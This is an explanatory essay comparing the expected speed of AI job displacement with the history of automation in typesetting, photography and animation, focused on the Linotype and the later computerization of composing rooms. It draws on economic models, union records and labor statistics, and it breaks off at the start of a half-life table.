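# What past automation of creative work reveals about how fast AI will displace workers

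## What would it mean for AI to displace workers faster?

Automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people did for pay, has reached creative trades several times. Compositors set type and arranged it into pages by hand until the Linotype machine spread through newspaper offices in the 1890s, and computers later replaced the Linotype. Digital cameras removed most of the paid work of developing film and making prints. Software replaced much of the drawing, tracing and coloring that animators did on paper and clear sheets. The most recent case is generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request after training on large collections of examples.

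Many people expect AI to displace workers much faster than earlier waves of automation did. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI's effects would be broader and "much faster" than those of past technologies. A testable version of this claim is that workers will lose work or pay sooner after a usable AI product arrives than they did after earlier technologies arrived in typesetting, photography or animation.

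Creative work is a useful test case because its trades have been automated repeatedly, so we can see how earlier cases ended, and because generative AI reached it early, with image generators and chatbots open to the public by the end of 2022. In *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond (2023) argue for using history this way because past episodes show the whole cycle of a labor-replacing technology, while the effects of recent technologies are incomplete and hard to separate from those of trade and offshoring. They also caution that a precedent should match in scale, and that the First Industrial Revolution may be the only one big enough to compare with what technologists now forecast. A displaced compositor could look for work in trades that the Linotype did not affect. If AI reaches most office work at once, displaced workers would have fewer such alternatives, and evidence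 from the creative trades may lead us to underestimate how long people take to recover.

### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A job is made up of separate tasks. An illustrator reads a brief, sketches, discusses the sketches with the client, redraws them and sends an invoice. Software might take over the sketching but not the discussions with the client.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform or speed up. The best-known estimate is from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which assessed 19,265 task descriptions from a database of US occupations. It counted a task as exposed if a language model (generative AI for text), or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it with no loss of quality. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19%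 had at least half.

That 19% measures exposure to AI and is not a forecast of lost jobs. Eloundou and colleagues made no prediction about timing, and their measure does not separate tasks where AI helps the worker from tasks where it replaces the worker. The scores also vary with the AI model that assigns them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the same scoring rules to three newer models and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold across them. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

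People don't use language models for every task the models could speed up. In March 2026, Anthropic compared theoretical estimates of those tasks with records of how people used its Claude models at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but recorded use of Claude covered 33%.

### Potential and actual displacement

Displacement here means loss of work or pay because a technology does tasks that people did for money. It includes jobs that employers never fill as well as layoffs. Counting only layoffs can miss most of this loss. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside 300 people. When an AI worker costs 70% of a human wage, about 12 fewer people end up employed, and reduced hiring accounts for 5 of those. When the AI costs as much as a person, firms lay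 off nobody, but almost 28 fewer people have work. The simulation's parameters are stylized, and its numbers don't describe a real market.

The economist George Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, also distinguished potential from actual displacement, which matters for any claim about speed. Potential displacement is the number of workers whose former output the installed machines could produce if total output stayed the same. Actual displacement is the number who lost their work.

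Invented numbers can illustrate his method for calculating the potential figure. Suppose printers install 100 machines, and an operator sets as much type in an hour as four hand workers. The machines can then do the work of 400 hand workers. If half the machines run a second shift, the figure rises to 600. If operators work eight hours a day where hand workers did ten, it falls to 480.

Far fewer than 480 people can lose their jobs. The machines require 150 operators, and if employers retrain hand workers for those posts, 150 of them stay employed. New operators are also slow at first, and cheaper typesetting leads publishers to print more. Barnett found all three effects in the real case. Harry Jerome's *Mechanization in Industry* (1934) likewise distinguished actual cuts in a factory's crew from the labor a machine saves after accounting for higher output. Forecasts based on what a technology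 can do are estimates of potential displacement, even when they are labeled as something else.

Barnett listed how quickly a machine is introduced as one of five factors that determine how much displacement it causes. The other four are how easily workers can move within the trade, how much the machine raises demand for the product, how much labor it saves, and how useful the old skill remains.

### Why cheaper output can add jobs or remove them

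Demand can reverse the effect of automation on employment. Suppose a city has 100 illustrators, each making 10 pictures a week and selling them for $100 each. New software lets each illustrator make 20 a week, and competition pushes the price down to $50.

If customers go from buying 1,000 pictures a week to 1,200, then 60 illustrators can make them all, and 40 lose their work. If customers buy 3,000, the city needs 150 illustrators. At 2,000, it still needs 100. John A. Hobson used the same proportions in 1893, when he observed that halving a price might triple the sales of one class of goods and raise those of another by only 20%.

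Economists summarize the customers' response as the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise for each 1% fall in price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out the simplest model. If wages stay put and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers, then multiplying output per worker by k multiplies employment by k^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. Above 1, employment grows; below 1, it shrinks. For the 100 illustrators:

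| Elasticity of demand | Illustrators after output per worker doubles | Illustrators after it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 200 |

Productivity gains so far are smaller than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts them at 15–30% in most workplace experiments. With a 25% gain, employment would go from 100 illustrators to 89 if the elasticity of demand were 0.5, and to 112 if it were 1.5.

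The right-hand column of the table complicates the claim about speed. A more powerful tool increases job losses where demand is inelastic and job gains where it is elastic. So, as Bessen argues, the pace of technical change alone does not determine what happens to employment. Amodei has also invoked the elastic case, under its older name, the Jevons paradox, but with the caveat that AI is moving faster than past technologies (Fortune, 2026).

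One reason this is only partly reassuring is that demand becomes less elastic as a market fills up. When a product is expensive, a price cut brings in many new buyers and uses, but once most people have what they want, further cuts add little demand. Bessen estimates that the elasticity for American cotton cloth was roughly 2.1 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995, so the same kind of progress that once added mill jobs later removed them.

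The model also assumes that every picture still needs an illustrator. If software does the whole job, it can meet extra demand without more illustrators. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen could attribute the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, largely to automation, which suggests that complete replacement is rare. But Fofanah's simulation, where AI fills entire positions, shows how much this assumption matters. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and the rise drops below one point only when the elasticity reaches about 4.

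### Four intervals

"Faster" could refer to at least four different stretches of time, and a technology may be quick through one and slow through the next.

1. Invention to usable product. The clock starts when someone shows that the technique works, and stops when a product that a business could rely on goes on sale.
2. Product to majority adoption. The clock stops when most employers in the trade use the product. This is the adoption lag.
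3. Adoption to falling employment or pay. The clock stops when a lasting drop appears that other causes do not explain.
4. Loss to resettlement. The clock stops when the people who lost work have settled into something else or retired.

*AI as Normal Technology* similarly distinguishes between methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, with different evidence for each. Test scores measure how good a model is and surveys measure how many people use it, but only employment and pay records can show whether anyone lost work.

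Much of the talk about unprecedented speed concerns the second interval. Anthropic (2025) noted that 40% of US employees reported using AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. This is evidence of quick uptake, but the 40% figure includes employees who use AI for anything, which is a looser standard than a majority of employers in a trade relying on it. Older methods can also stay in use long after better ones appear. Schneider and Vipond give the example of sailing ships, which remained in service long into the age of steam.

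The third interval can be negative, because early adopters may cut staff, or undercut their rivals' prices, well before most of the trade has adopted the technology. The worst years for hand compositors came while newspapers were still installing machines. If demand is elastic enough, employment never falls, so the interval never ends.

The fourth is the hardest to time because it requires following individuals, not just counting jobs. Schneider and Vipond report that mechanization in British bootmaking created nearly as many jobs as it destroyed, but that the people who had held the old jobs did not move into the new ones. Skill reallocation, the movement of tasks, workers and pay from old skills to others, can therefore look complete in the totals while the original workers are worse off.

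### Measuring a decline by its half-life

Trades differ in size and records cover different spans of years, so comparing them requires a common unit. One is the half-life, the time an occupation takes to lose half its workers at its average rate of decline:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N0/N1)

N0 is the number of workers at the start, N1 the number at the end, t the years between the two counts, and ln the natural logarithm. The formula assumes that the occupation loses the same percentage of its workers every year. Suppose a trade shrinks from 20,000 workers to 12,000 in eight years. Then ln(20,000/12,000) is 0.511, ln 2 is 0.693, and T is 8 × 0.693 / 0.511, or about 10.9 years. The trade loses 6.2% of its remaining workers each year.

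As a rough benchmark, if careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, an occupation shrinks by half in 20 years when employers stop hiring and everyone stays until retirement. A half-life near 20 years can therefore occur without layoffs, while a half-life of five years means that many workers left mid-career, voluntarily or not.

The formula misleads in several situations. The most common problem is noisy survey data, especially for small occupations over short periods. If an occupation actually shrinks from 10,000 workers to 9,000 in two years, its half-life is 13 years. But if each count can be off by 5% in either direction, the calculated half-life could be anywhere from under 7 years to more than 260.

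Job titles also change. When a statistical agency moves half the workers in an occupation into a new category, recorded employment in the old one falls by half, even though nobody has lost work.

Declines are also often unsteady. If a trade holds at 10,000 workers for ten years and then drops to 2,500 in four, its half-life is seven years when measured over all 14 years, but two years when measured from the start of the drop. Both figures are valid, but using one method for typesetters and the other for illustrators would create an artificial difference between them. The formula also counts only the number of workers, so it would show no decline in a trade whose members all kept working at half their former pay.

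### Other causes that look like displacement

Recessions are the most obvious other cause of job losses. Employers cut staff in a downturn whether or not they have bought a machine, and they may also install one then, which makes the two causes hard to separate. Bessen's demand model tracks employment in American textiles, steel and cars well over long periods, but actual employment fell notably below the model's predictions in the Great Depression.

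Outsourcing moves work to a cheaper firm or country. The local jobs disappear, and someone elsewhere does the same tasks in the same way. Creative work that can be sent as a file is especially easy to send abroad, and it is also the easiest to automate with software, so outsourcing and automation tend to displace the same people.

Work can disappear because tastes change. The 1950 census listed boardinghouse keepers, but the modern list doesn't because, Bessen notes, demand for their services declined. Demand for a style of illustration or a film format can also decline without any machine doing the artist's tasks.

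Finally, customers may start doing the work themselves. Someone who lays out their own flyer or takes their own wedding pictures replaces a professional's paid hours with unpaid ones. Technology usually makes this possible, so it partly counts as displacement. But it makes displacement harder to date, because it can begin before any professional firm adopts the technology, and surveys of employers will miss it.

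Researchers usually guard against such confusions with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. If employment falls 12% among exposed workers and 5% among comparable workers whom the technology did not reach, the estimated effect of the technology is a drop of 7 percentage points. The method works only if employment in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the technology, which is not always the case. Anthropic found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, unemployment rose much more among workers with little exposure to AI, who were more likely to have in-person jobs.

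## What did the Linotype do to typesetters' jobs and pay?

Barnett had no comparison group of this kind when he studied the Linotype's spread in the United States. He had the manufacturer's production figures, the printers' union's counts, and a survey of New York printing offices from the years when the machines arrived. His study, first published in 1904, covers 1887 to 1903. He judged that the trade had adjusted by 1903.

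### From type case to keyboard

Hand compositors picked metal types, each with one letter on it, one by one from a shallow compartmented tray called a case and lined them up in a holder as wide as the column. If a line came up short, they justified it by widening the spaces between words until it filled the column. After printing, they put every type back in its compartment, a chore called distribution. In *Mergenthaler Linotype Machines*, an 1896 address to engineers in Sydney, Franks estimated that distribution cut a compositor's net output from 1,500 letters an hour to 1,000.

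American printers measured output in ems, squares as wide as the type is high, and 1,000 ems came to about 370 words. Barnett estimated that hand compositors averaged no more than 1,000 ems an hour. The average may have been lower. *Twilight of the Velocipede* (Wright, 2026) gives 700 as the normal rate around 1870, when a New York compositor became famous for setting 2,064 in an hour.

Inventors had been trying to mechanize typesetting for decades. *The Gender of the Machine* (Jarrige, 2007) describes the pianotype, which two industrialists patented in 1840. Pressing a key dropped a type from a tube into line. Some newspapers bought later machines of this sort, but workers still had to justify each line by hand (History of Information, *Why Linotype Succeeded*) and distribute the types afterwards. *Rogers' Typograph Versus Mergenthaler's Linotype* (Goble, 1986) reports that such machines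 could need up to three people.

The Linotype, which the German-born watchmaker Ottmar Mergenthaler developed in Baltimore, did away with separate pieces of type. Each key released a small brass mold of one letter. The molds collected in a row, with a pair of sliding wedges between words, and the machine pushed the wedges up until the row filled the column. It then forced molten metal into the molds to cast the line as one solid bar. Each letter's molds had their own pattern of notches, which guided them back to the right channel for reuse. One operator did the whole job, and because printers could melt down the used bars, there was almost no type to sort back into cases.

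### A slow start, then a rush

The *New York Tribune* first used the machine in July 1886. Barnett obtained the number built each year for the United States and Canada:

| Year | Linotypes built |
|---|---|
| 1887–1891 | 55 to 69 a year |
| 1892 | 288 |
| 1893 | 568 |
| 1894 | 890 |
| 1895 | 1,076 |
| 1896 | 757 |
| 1897–1903 | 510 to 891 a year |

Goble's account suggests two main reasons for the five slow years. First, the early machines worked badly. Whitelaw Reid, who published the *Tribune* and was president of the Linotype company, told its stockholders in early 1888 that expenses had risen at every newspaper that had seriously tried the machines. Second, the investors, many of them newspaper publishers, had at one point given themselves exclusive rights to the Linotype in their own cities. The company showed an improved model in February 1890 and dropped the exclusive rights that fall.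 Patent fights with a rival machine continued until 1895, when the company bought the rival for $415,000, but Linotype production was already growing rapidly by then.

In one week of May 1889, 31 men on Linotypes at the *Tribune* set twice as much type as the same number had set by hand in 1885, according to the Alexander S. Lawson Archive's *December 13*. That gain was about half of what operators achieved later.

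How long adoption took depends on which model counts as the first usable one. Barnett put the period of introduction at no more than ten years, which is about right for the 1890 model but too short for the 1886 one. He found similar or shorter periods for other machines that any employer could buy or lease, including about seven years for a stone-planing machine and five or six for two kinds of bottle-making machine. Barnett thought adoption was slowed mainly by imperfect machines, the time it took to adapt them to more products, and patent owners who restricted their use. He thought manufacturers' inertia, which economists of his day had blamed, mattered little. The Linotype stayed in use long after its introduction, and the *New York Times* didn't replace it with computers until July 1978 (Library of Congress, 2022).

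### What the machines could have displaced

By Barnett's count, about 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada on January 1, 1904. Operators set 4,000 to 6,000 ems an hour. He took the low end, which made one operator equal to four hand compositors, and worked through the estimate in three steps:

1. 7,500 machines × 4 hand compositors = 30,000.
2. Many offices ran two or three shifts, and there were about 1.5 operators per machine. 30,000 × 1.5 = 45,000.
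3. Operators worked about eight hours a day where hand compositors had worked ten. 45,000 × 0.8 = 36,000.

This is Barnett's figure for potential displacement. For scale, census figures that Barnett cites imply that the United States had about 106,000 printers and compositors in 1900. The machines needed roughly 11,000 operators. If former hand compositors had taken all of those jobs and output had not grown, about 25,000 people would still have been displaced.

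Barnett's estimate of 36,000 is sensitive to the ratio of four to one that it uses. *Productivity of Labor in Newspaper Printing* (Kjaer, 1929), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, used 1896 records of the time needed to set four newspaper pages. Five hand composing rooms averaged 350 hours of work, and five rooms with machines averaged 57, a ratio of about six to one. Replacing four with six in Barnett's calculation raises the result to 54,000, so his estimate is more likely too low than too high.

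### What happened in New York

The best count of actual job losses comes from 15 New York offices that reported to the local union's secretary in 1895. They had installed 293 Linotypes, and the number of printers they employed had fallen from 1,512 to 968, a loss of 544 jobs (36%), or fewer than two per machine.

Retraining explains most of the gap between two jobs and four. Between 300 and 400 of the offices' printers had moved to the machines, so the number of hand-setting jobs lost was nearer 850 to 950, or about three per machine. The operators were also still learning. They averaged 3,445 ems an hour, and Barnett found that speeds of 4,000 to 5,000 came only after many of them had some years of experience on the machine.

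The count covers all printers, including many whose work the Linotype did not affect, so the percentage loss among people who set plain text must have been higher. Before the machines came, the offices had also used 396 substitutes to fill in for absent regulars, and the survey does not show how many of them still got work.

### Why printing grew enough to absorb the loss

Cheaper typesetting immediately created some extra work. Hand composition cost so much that many newspapers had been filling space with "plate matter", text they bought already cast in metal. Most offices with Linotypes stopped using it and set their own text. Publishers also added typesetting capacity for the last hours before the presses ran, and editors became more willing to discard copy that was already in type.

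The larger increase in demand for typesetting came after 1896. As their costs fell, newspapers competed by adding pages, and book and commercial printers competed on price. A trade journal complained in 1896 that probably fewer than one in ten firms with typesetting machines were making more profit than before, because customers were getting most of the benefit. According to Barnett, from 1897 onward growing demand created more typesetting work than the machines saved. Printers and publishers generally believed that newspapers which had installed Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before. This was an opinion rather than a count, but it suggests that employment at those newspapers recovered in about five years.

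Newspapers grew by adding pages, which made more work for compositors. Compositors set each page only once, however many copies the presses print, so if publishers had instead cut their prices and sold more copies of the same paper, the extra work would have gone to pressmen. Kjaer gives the example of a newspaper whose daily issue grew from 12 pages in 1896 to 24 in 1916 and 36 in 1926. The number of wage earners in newspaper and periodical production rose 40% between 1889 and 1919.

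It is harder to say how much of this growth the Linotype caused. Presses had improved even more than typesetting. Printing and folding 10,000 copies of a four-page paper took 250 hours of work on hand presses in 1896 and about three on rotary ones, so newspapers would probably have grown somewhat thicker even without the Linotype. It seems clear that elastic demand and growth from other sources together added more typesetting work than the machine saved.

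Other trades did much worse. Barnett estimated that machines had pushed about half of American stonecutters out of their trade between 1900 and 1915. Planed stone became cheaper, but builders were turning to concrete and terra cotta, so sales did not rise enough to help. Skilled employment in glass-bottle blowing fell from 10,000 in 1908 to at most 4,000 in 1917, fast enough to halve in less than seven years, even though bottle production was growing rapidly. One worker on the latest automatic machine made as many bottles as 18 blowers, a much greater saving of labor than the Linotype's.

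### The depression of the 1890s

The years with the most machines were also years of severe depression. Barnett thought no safe estimate of unemployment was possible, and he did not try to say how many printers would have lost work without the Linotype. One of his few figures comes from the small German-language printers' union, where 20% of members were out of work in October 1893. Makers had built only 1,160 Linotypes by the end of that year, compared with 8,618 by 1903, so the depression probably explains most of that 20%.

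The slump may also have led publishers to install some of the machines sooner, to cut costs. And since business revived in the later 1890s, part of the recovery that looks like a response to cheap typesetting was due to the end of the slump. The union's journal printed far fewer complaints about displacement after 1896, which fits both explanations.

### Who lost their place

The people who did not recover were mostly older men who had specialized in "straight matter", the plain columns of text that the Linotype handled best. They could not type fast enough on its keyboard, and years of specialization had left them unfit for the jobs the machine did not affect, such as laying out advertisements. Employers filled openings in those jobs mainly with newcomers.

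At first, displaced compositors crowded in as substitutes at the offices that still set type by hand, and some union branches limited members to five days' work a week to spread the work. Some compositors formed partnerships that sold ready-set type at prices below the union's scale. Others started small cooperative newspapers or moved to towns that had no machines yet. Many left printing, and Barnett has no figures for what they earned afterwards.

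Women also gained little. They made up about 15% of American printers and compositors in 1900, but only about 5% of machine operators in 1904. Barnett cites this as evidence that employers weren't replacing men with cheaper labor. It could equally mean that women had trouble getting jobs on the machines, since the union controlled most of the large newspaper offices and, as Wright notes, most of its branches had long refused to admit women.

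### Hours and pay for those who stayed

Hand compositors on newspapers usually worked at least ten hours a day, including the time spent returning type to its cases. By 1904, 68% of the union's agreements for machine operators capped the week at 48 hours, and Barnett estimated that 80 to 90% of union operators had that limit. Publishers resisted little because machine composition was cheap and they mainly wanted more output just before press time. Operators agreed that machine work was more exhausting than setting type by hand.

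Pay is harder to compare, because hand compositors earned a price per 1,000 ems and operators earned a weekly wage. Barnett assumed that a hand compositor set 1,000 ems an hour and compared union rates in ten large cities. His text puts the increase in hourly pay at about 20%, but his table does not agree with that, and the table's own averages for 1904 are slightly wrong:

| Average for ten cities | Day work | Night work |
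|---|---|---|
| Hand compositors, 1891, per 1,000 ems | 39.6¢ | 44.2¢ |
| Operators, 1904, per hour, as printed | 51¢ | 57¢ |
| Operators, 1904, per hour, recalculated from the city figures | 49.1¢ | 55.4¢ |

The minimum hourly rate rose 29% according to the printed averages. The recalculated averages, which are probably the best reading of the data, show a rise of 24% for day work and 25% for night work. Minimum pay for a full day hardly changed, from $3.96 for ten hours by hand to $3.93 for eight hours at the machine. Actual earnings rose somewhat, because more operators than hand compositors earned above the minimum.

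The true rise may have been much larger. If hand compositors averaged 700 ems an hour, as Wright suggests, they earned about 28 cents an hour, and the increase for day work would be 77%. Kjaer's figures for 1896 also suggest a large increase. Setting four pages by machine instead of by hand reduced the hours by 84% but the wage bill by only 53%, from $72.16 to $33.64. Hourly pay was therefore about 21 cents in the hand rooms and 59 cents in the machine rooms. Much of this difference must reflect location, since the machines were concentrated at the larger dailies, and big cities paid more.

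These comparisons leave out the people who lost their jobs. They show that typesetting paid better per hour after the Linotype, but older men could still have suffered large losses.

### Why trained printers got the machines

The International Typographical Union decided early not to oppose the Linotype. In 1888, with fewer than 100 machines in use, its convention recommended that local branches recognize typesetting machines and try to have union members run them. An 1889 rule required offices under union control to employ "practical printers" as operators. The branches then agreed on temporary lower wages for printers learning the keyboard, and several large ones bought or rented machines for members to practice on. Until 1903 the union almost entirely barred apprentices from productive work on the machines, which reserved the openings for displaced compositors.

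The union also advised against cutting rates for hand typesetting to compete with the machine. Its president, William Prescott, warned in 1894 that those rates would have to fall by 40 to 60%, and that almost any unskilled job would then pay better.

Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, told a federal commission that the union's strength had prevented a disaster, and one of his organizers said that without the union, typists would be running the machines. Barnett argued instead that printers got the work because they were the most profitable people to employ. A Linotype cost about $3,000, and its upkeep and floor space cost the same whether it produced a lot or a little, so a slow operator was expensive even at a low wage. Nearly everything a compositor knew remained useful on the machine, except where each letter lay in the case.

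His best evidence is that non-union offices, where the rule did not apply, also hired printers as operators. Several employers had tried unskilled workers and given up. Bottle blowers are a useful comparison. They also had a strong union, but they didn't try to claim the jobs on the automatic bottle machine, whose speed did not depend on the people tending it.

I find no reason in this evidence to doubt the main point, but it does not make the union irrelevant.

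As Barnett himself noted, the non-union offices hired operators whom union offices had trained. Outsiders had few chances to learn. Profit probably explains why compositors ran the machines at all. The union's policy had more effect on which compositors got to run them, how quickly they learned, and how many hours they worked.

### Melbourne

Melbourne newspapers cut jobs far more deeply. The *Herald* installed Linotypes in 1895, and the other dailies soon followed. According to the Old Treasury Building, a museum in the city, the *Age* immediately cut its staff from 120 to 44, and the *Argus* cut its staff to 20. The museum says both papers discharged over two-thirds of their compositors, although its figures for the *Age* come to 63%. AustLit's *Print Workers* (2014) also reports that two-thirds of compositors on Australian daily newspapers lost their jobs.

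The contrast with New York's 36% may arise partly because that figure includes printers whom the machine did not affect. But Melbourne's publishers also bought more mature machines, each of which replaced five or six compositors, to save money during a depression. The Australian unions reserved the machines for trained male printers, much as the American union did, but this did not prevent the dismissals.

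AustLit notes that growing output made up for the lost jobs in the longer run, and that the printers who remained won higher earnings and shorter hours. By 1926, Linotype operators at the Melbourne *Herald* averaged £12 to £14 a week, about three times the basic male wage. Help was harder to find for the compositors who lost their jobs in the 1890s. In May 1898, the union in Auckland met to discuss members whom the Linotype had put out of work. The Press Association's *The Type-Setting Machine* reported that New Zealand's Premier had written to offer them land on easy terms.

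## How long did computers take to end typesetting as a trade?

American typesetters recovered from the Linotype within about a decade, but computers ended their trade over about forty years. Computers reached composing rooms in the early 1960s, and by the early 2000s typesetting had become a minor part of other people's jobs. Some of the steps were quick. A large newspaper, for example, could replace all its Linotypes in a few years. The whole decline took decades mainly because each new system removed a different task, and compositors who lost one task usually had others left to do.

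### Which tasks left, and who took them over

In 1960, workers in a composing room still typed each text on a Linotype, decided where every line should end, cast the lines in metal and arranged them into pages with headlines and pictures.

Typing at the Linotype was the first part of the trade to disappear. An operator at a separate keyboard punched a pattern of holes into paper tape for each letter, and a reader attached to the Linotype turned the holes back into keystrokes. The typing could now be done outside the composing room, or even in another city, because news agencies could send one tape by wire to many newspapers. Tape operators still needed some of the compositor's judgment to choose where to break each line and how to hyphenate words. Computers then took over those decisions. The operator typed continuous text and a program worked out the line endings and spacing, so the operator's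 job became close to ordinary typing.

Computer typesetting spread quickly. One trade press report collected by Grunwald (1971) put the number of installations worldwide at 77 in the mid-1960s and 1,093 in 1969. The United States had about 900.

Phototypesetting did away with metal type, so nobody had to cast lines any more. According to the careers publisher Vault, the machine projected an image of each letter onto photographic film or paper, and a punched or magnetic tape controlled the order and position of the letters. Instead of locking metal into a frame, compositors cut out strips of photographic paper and pasted them onto a board the size of the page. This "paste-up" was still done in the composing room, but it took less skill. Lewis (1997), in *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs in the Printing Industry*, cites earlier research on newspapers by Kalleberg and colleagues, which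 found that many composing-room workers had been reduced to paste-up and that their numbers had fallen drastically.

The speed of the new machines was a poor guide to how soon they would displace compositors. According to one report that Grunwald quotes, the first 20 of RCA's Videocomp typesetters, which went into service between 1967 and 1969, could have set every book published in the United States in a year. In theory, they could have displaced all the country's book compositors before 1970. Yet the *New York Times* was still running 160 Linotypes in 1978.

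Reporters used to type their stories, and compositors typed them again for the typesetting machine. During the 1970s, newspapers installed terminals that let reporters' and editors' keystrokes drive the machine, which removed the compositors' most important task. Reporters and editors already worked for the newspaper, so the change created no new jobs for displaced compositors.

Layout followed after 1985, when PageMaker, a page-layout program for Apple's Macintosh, and affordable laser printers started what became known as desktop publishing. Office workers, designers and printers' customers could now arrange text and pictures on a screen and print the finished page. *Prepress Technicians and Workers*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' career handbook, credits this software with eliminating most of the typesetting jobs that depended on older methods. (Prepress is all the work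 between a finished text or design and the printing press.)

Demand for typeset pages grew in this period too, as it had after the Linotype, but this time typesetters got little of the extra work. Joe Webb, a columnist for the printing trade site WhatTheyThink, compared US industry figures for 1987 with those of about 20 years later. Employment in book, magazine and miscellaneous publishing had risen from 176,000 to 300,000, while employment in the independent shops that set type, separated colors and made printing plates had fallen from 70,000 to 25,000. Thicker newspapers in 1900 had required more Linotype operators, but the writers, editors and designers who worked on a new magazine in 2000 set the type themselves alongside their other work.

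### New York, 1962 to 1978

New York's newspaper compositors delayed computerized typesetting longer than most. Their union, Local No. 6 of the International Typographical Union, went on strike against the *Times* in December 1962, with computerized typesetting as a central grievance. The stoppage spread within hours to the city's six other major papers and lasted 114 days.

History of Information's *The International Typographical Union Local No. 6 Goes on Strike* quotes the journalist Scott Sherman, who considers the strike a Pyrrhic victory. Newspapers elsewhere adopted phototypesetting during the 1960s anyway, with devastating results for their compositors. Sherman also blames the strike for the closing of four of the seven New York papers, partly because many readers switched to television news and did not come back. If he is right, many printers lost their jobs because of the fight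 over the machines, before any machine had replaced them. But television was a growing competitor anyway, and nobody can say how many of the four papers would have survived without the strike.

The union's position was much weaker by 1974. When Big Six struck the *Daily News* that May, the paper could still print two million copies a day with all its printers on strike. In July the union and the publishers agreed on an eleven-year contract that let the papers automate as they liked. In exchange, the publishers effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41.

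The *Times* set its last edition by Linotype on July 2, 1978, and switched to phototypesetting the next day, four years after the contract and more than fifteen years after the strike began.

The publishers gave the guarantee in exchange for permission to install the machines, so it slowed the loss of jobs but not the spread of the technology. Printers who were in the composing room in 1974 could stay until they retired. Sherman notes that the deal severely limited the local's ability to bring younger printers into the composing rooms, so most of the displacement took the form of jobs that the papers never filled. In late 2012, 38 years after the contract, one of the guaranteed printers was still on the *Times* payroll. Measured by that payroll, displacement would have looked like a gentle decline lasting decades, although the paper had stopped needing Linotype operators overnight.

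Other employers also protected workers from new technology, though rarely as strongly as New York's contract did. In *Technological change and employment*, Mark (1987) summarized Bureau of Labor Statistics research on 35 industries and concluded that new technology had led to relatively few layoffs. Employers often gave notice, retrained people and let retirements and departures shrink the workforce. Yet Mark's example of a craft replaced by electronics was typesetting, where employment had "declined sharply". Both findings can be true if employers mostly stopped hiring.

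### Typists' work at typists' wages

The Linotype had its own keyboard, with about 90 keys in an order that a typist would not recognize. Printers kept the work of operating it because people without a compositor's training were poor value for employers. They lost that advantage with tape and phototypesetting, whose keyboards mostly followed the typewriter. With a computer choosing the line endings, a good typist could do the work after a short introduction.

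Most typists were women (still 94% in 1998, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic origin*). Shops outside union control hired typists as keyboard operators for less than a union compositor earned. A publisher in a union town had to buy out the old workforce or wait for it to retire, while a non-union competitor could get the savings at once. That put pressure on union shops to settle.

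Women made up about 15% of printers and compositors in 1900. By 2002 they held 49% of the 3,817 jobs at the typesetting establishments in the *2002 EEO-1 Aggregate Report for Typesetting* (2002), from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. They still held a smaller share of the better jobs, with 38% of craft positions compared with 64% of laboring ones. The report covers only 25 establishments, and the industry had already lost most of its work by then.

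*Job Queues, Gender Queues* (Reskin and Roos 1990) covers typesetting among eleven occupations that women entered in large numbers after 1970, and its explanation for their entry does not depend on the keyboard. In its account, employers rank men ahead of women and workers rank jobs by attractiveness. When a job gets worse, men leave it or stop applying, and employers turn to women. In typesetting, this process is hard to distinguish from employers deliberately using new machines to hire cheaper labor, since both would produce lower pay and more women at about the same time. On either account, the number of people at typesetting keyboards understates the losses, because a shop that replaced ten union men with ten lower-paid women would show no change in employment.

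### Why the national count is hard to read before 2000

Most of the craft disappeared between 1970 and 2000, a period when the US government repeatedly changed its job categories. The 1980 census used a new classification. *Occupational reclassification and changes in distribution by gender* (1984) describes how statisticians had to recode a sample of the 1970 records under the new categories to find out how much of the apparent change since 1970 was real. The monthly household survey changed its categories in 1983, and Mark warns that figures from before and after are not strictly comparable. The 2000 census revised the categories again, and the Census Bureau had to redistribute its 1990 figures to match.

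These breaks matter more for typesetters than for most workers. A compositor who moved from a Linotype to a phototypesetter in 1975 and to a Macintosh in 1990 could have been classified under three official occupations without changing employers.

Webb's figures for prepress trade shops are a partial substitute, because they count people by the type of business they worked in rather than by job title. Employment in these shops fell from 70,000 to 25,000 over about 21 years, a half-life of 14 years. The figures leave out newspaper compositors, who had already lost many jobs to editors' terminals before 1987, so the number of typesetters as a whole may well have fallen faster.

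### A half-life for prepress workers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' continuous series *Employed full time* (2026) estimates that 57,000 people worked full time for an employer as prepress technicians in 2000, when the series begins, and 6,000 in 2025. Like most survey counts of small occupations, the series is noisy. Its estimates rose from 14,000 in 2018 to 27,000 in 2019, then fell to 12,000 in 2020, swings almost certainly too large to reflect real changes in employment.

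Averaging three years at each end removes some of the noise. The average for 2000–2002 is 53,300 and the average for 2023–2025 is 10,000. The middle years of those periods are 23 years apart, so the half-life is 23 × 0.693 / ln(53.3/10), or about nine and a half years. The occupation lost around 7% of its remaining workers each year. Using single years instead can change the answer by a factor of two:

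| Start | End | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|
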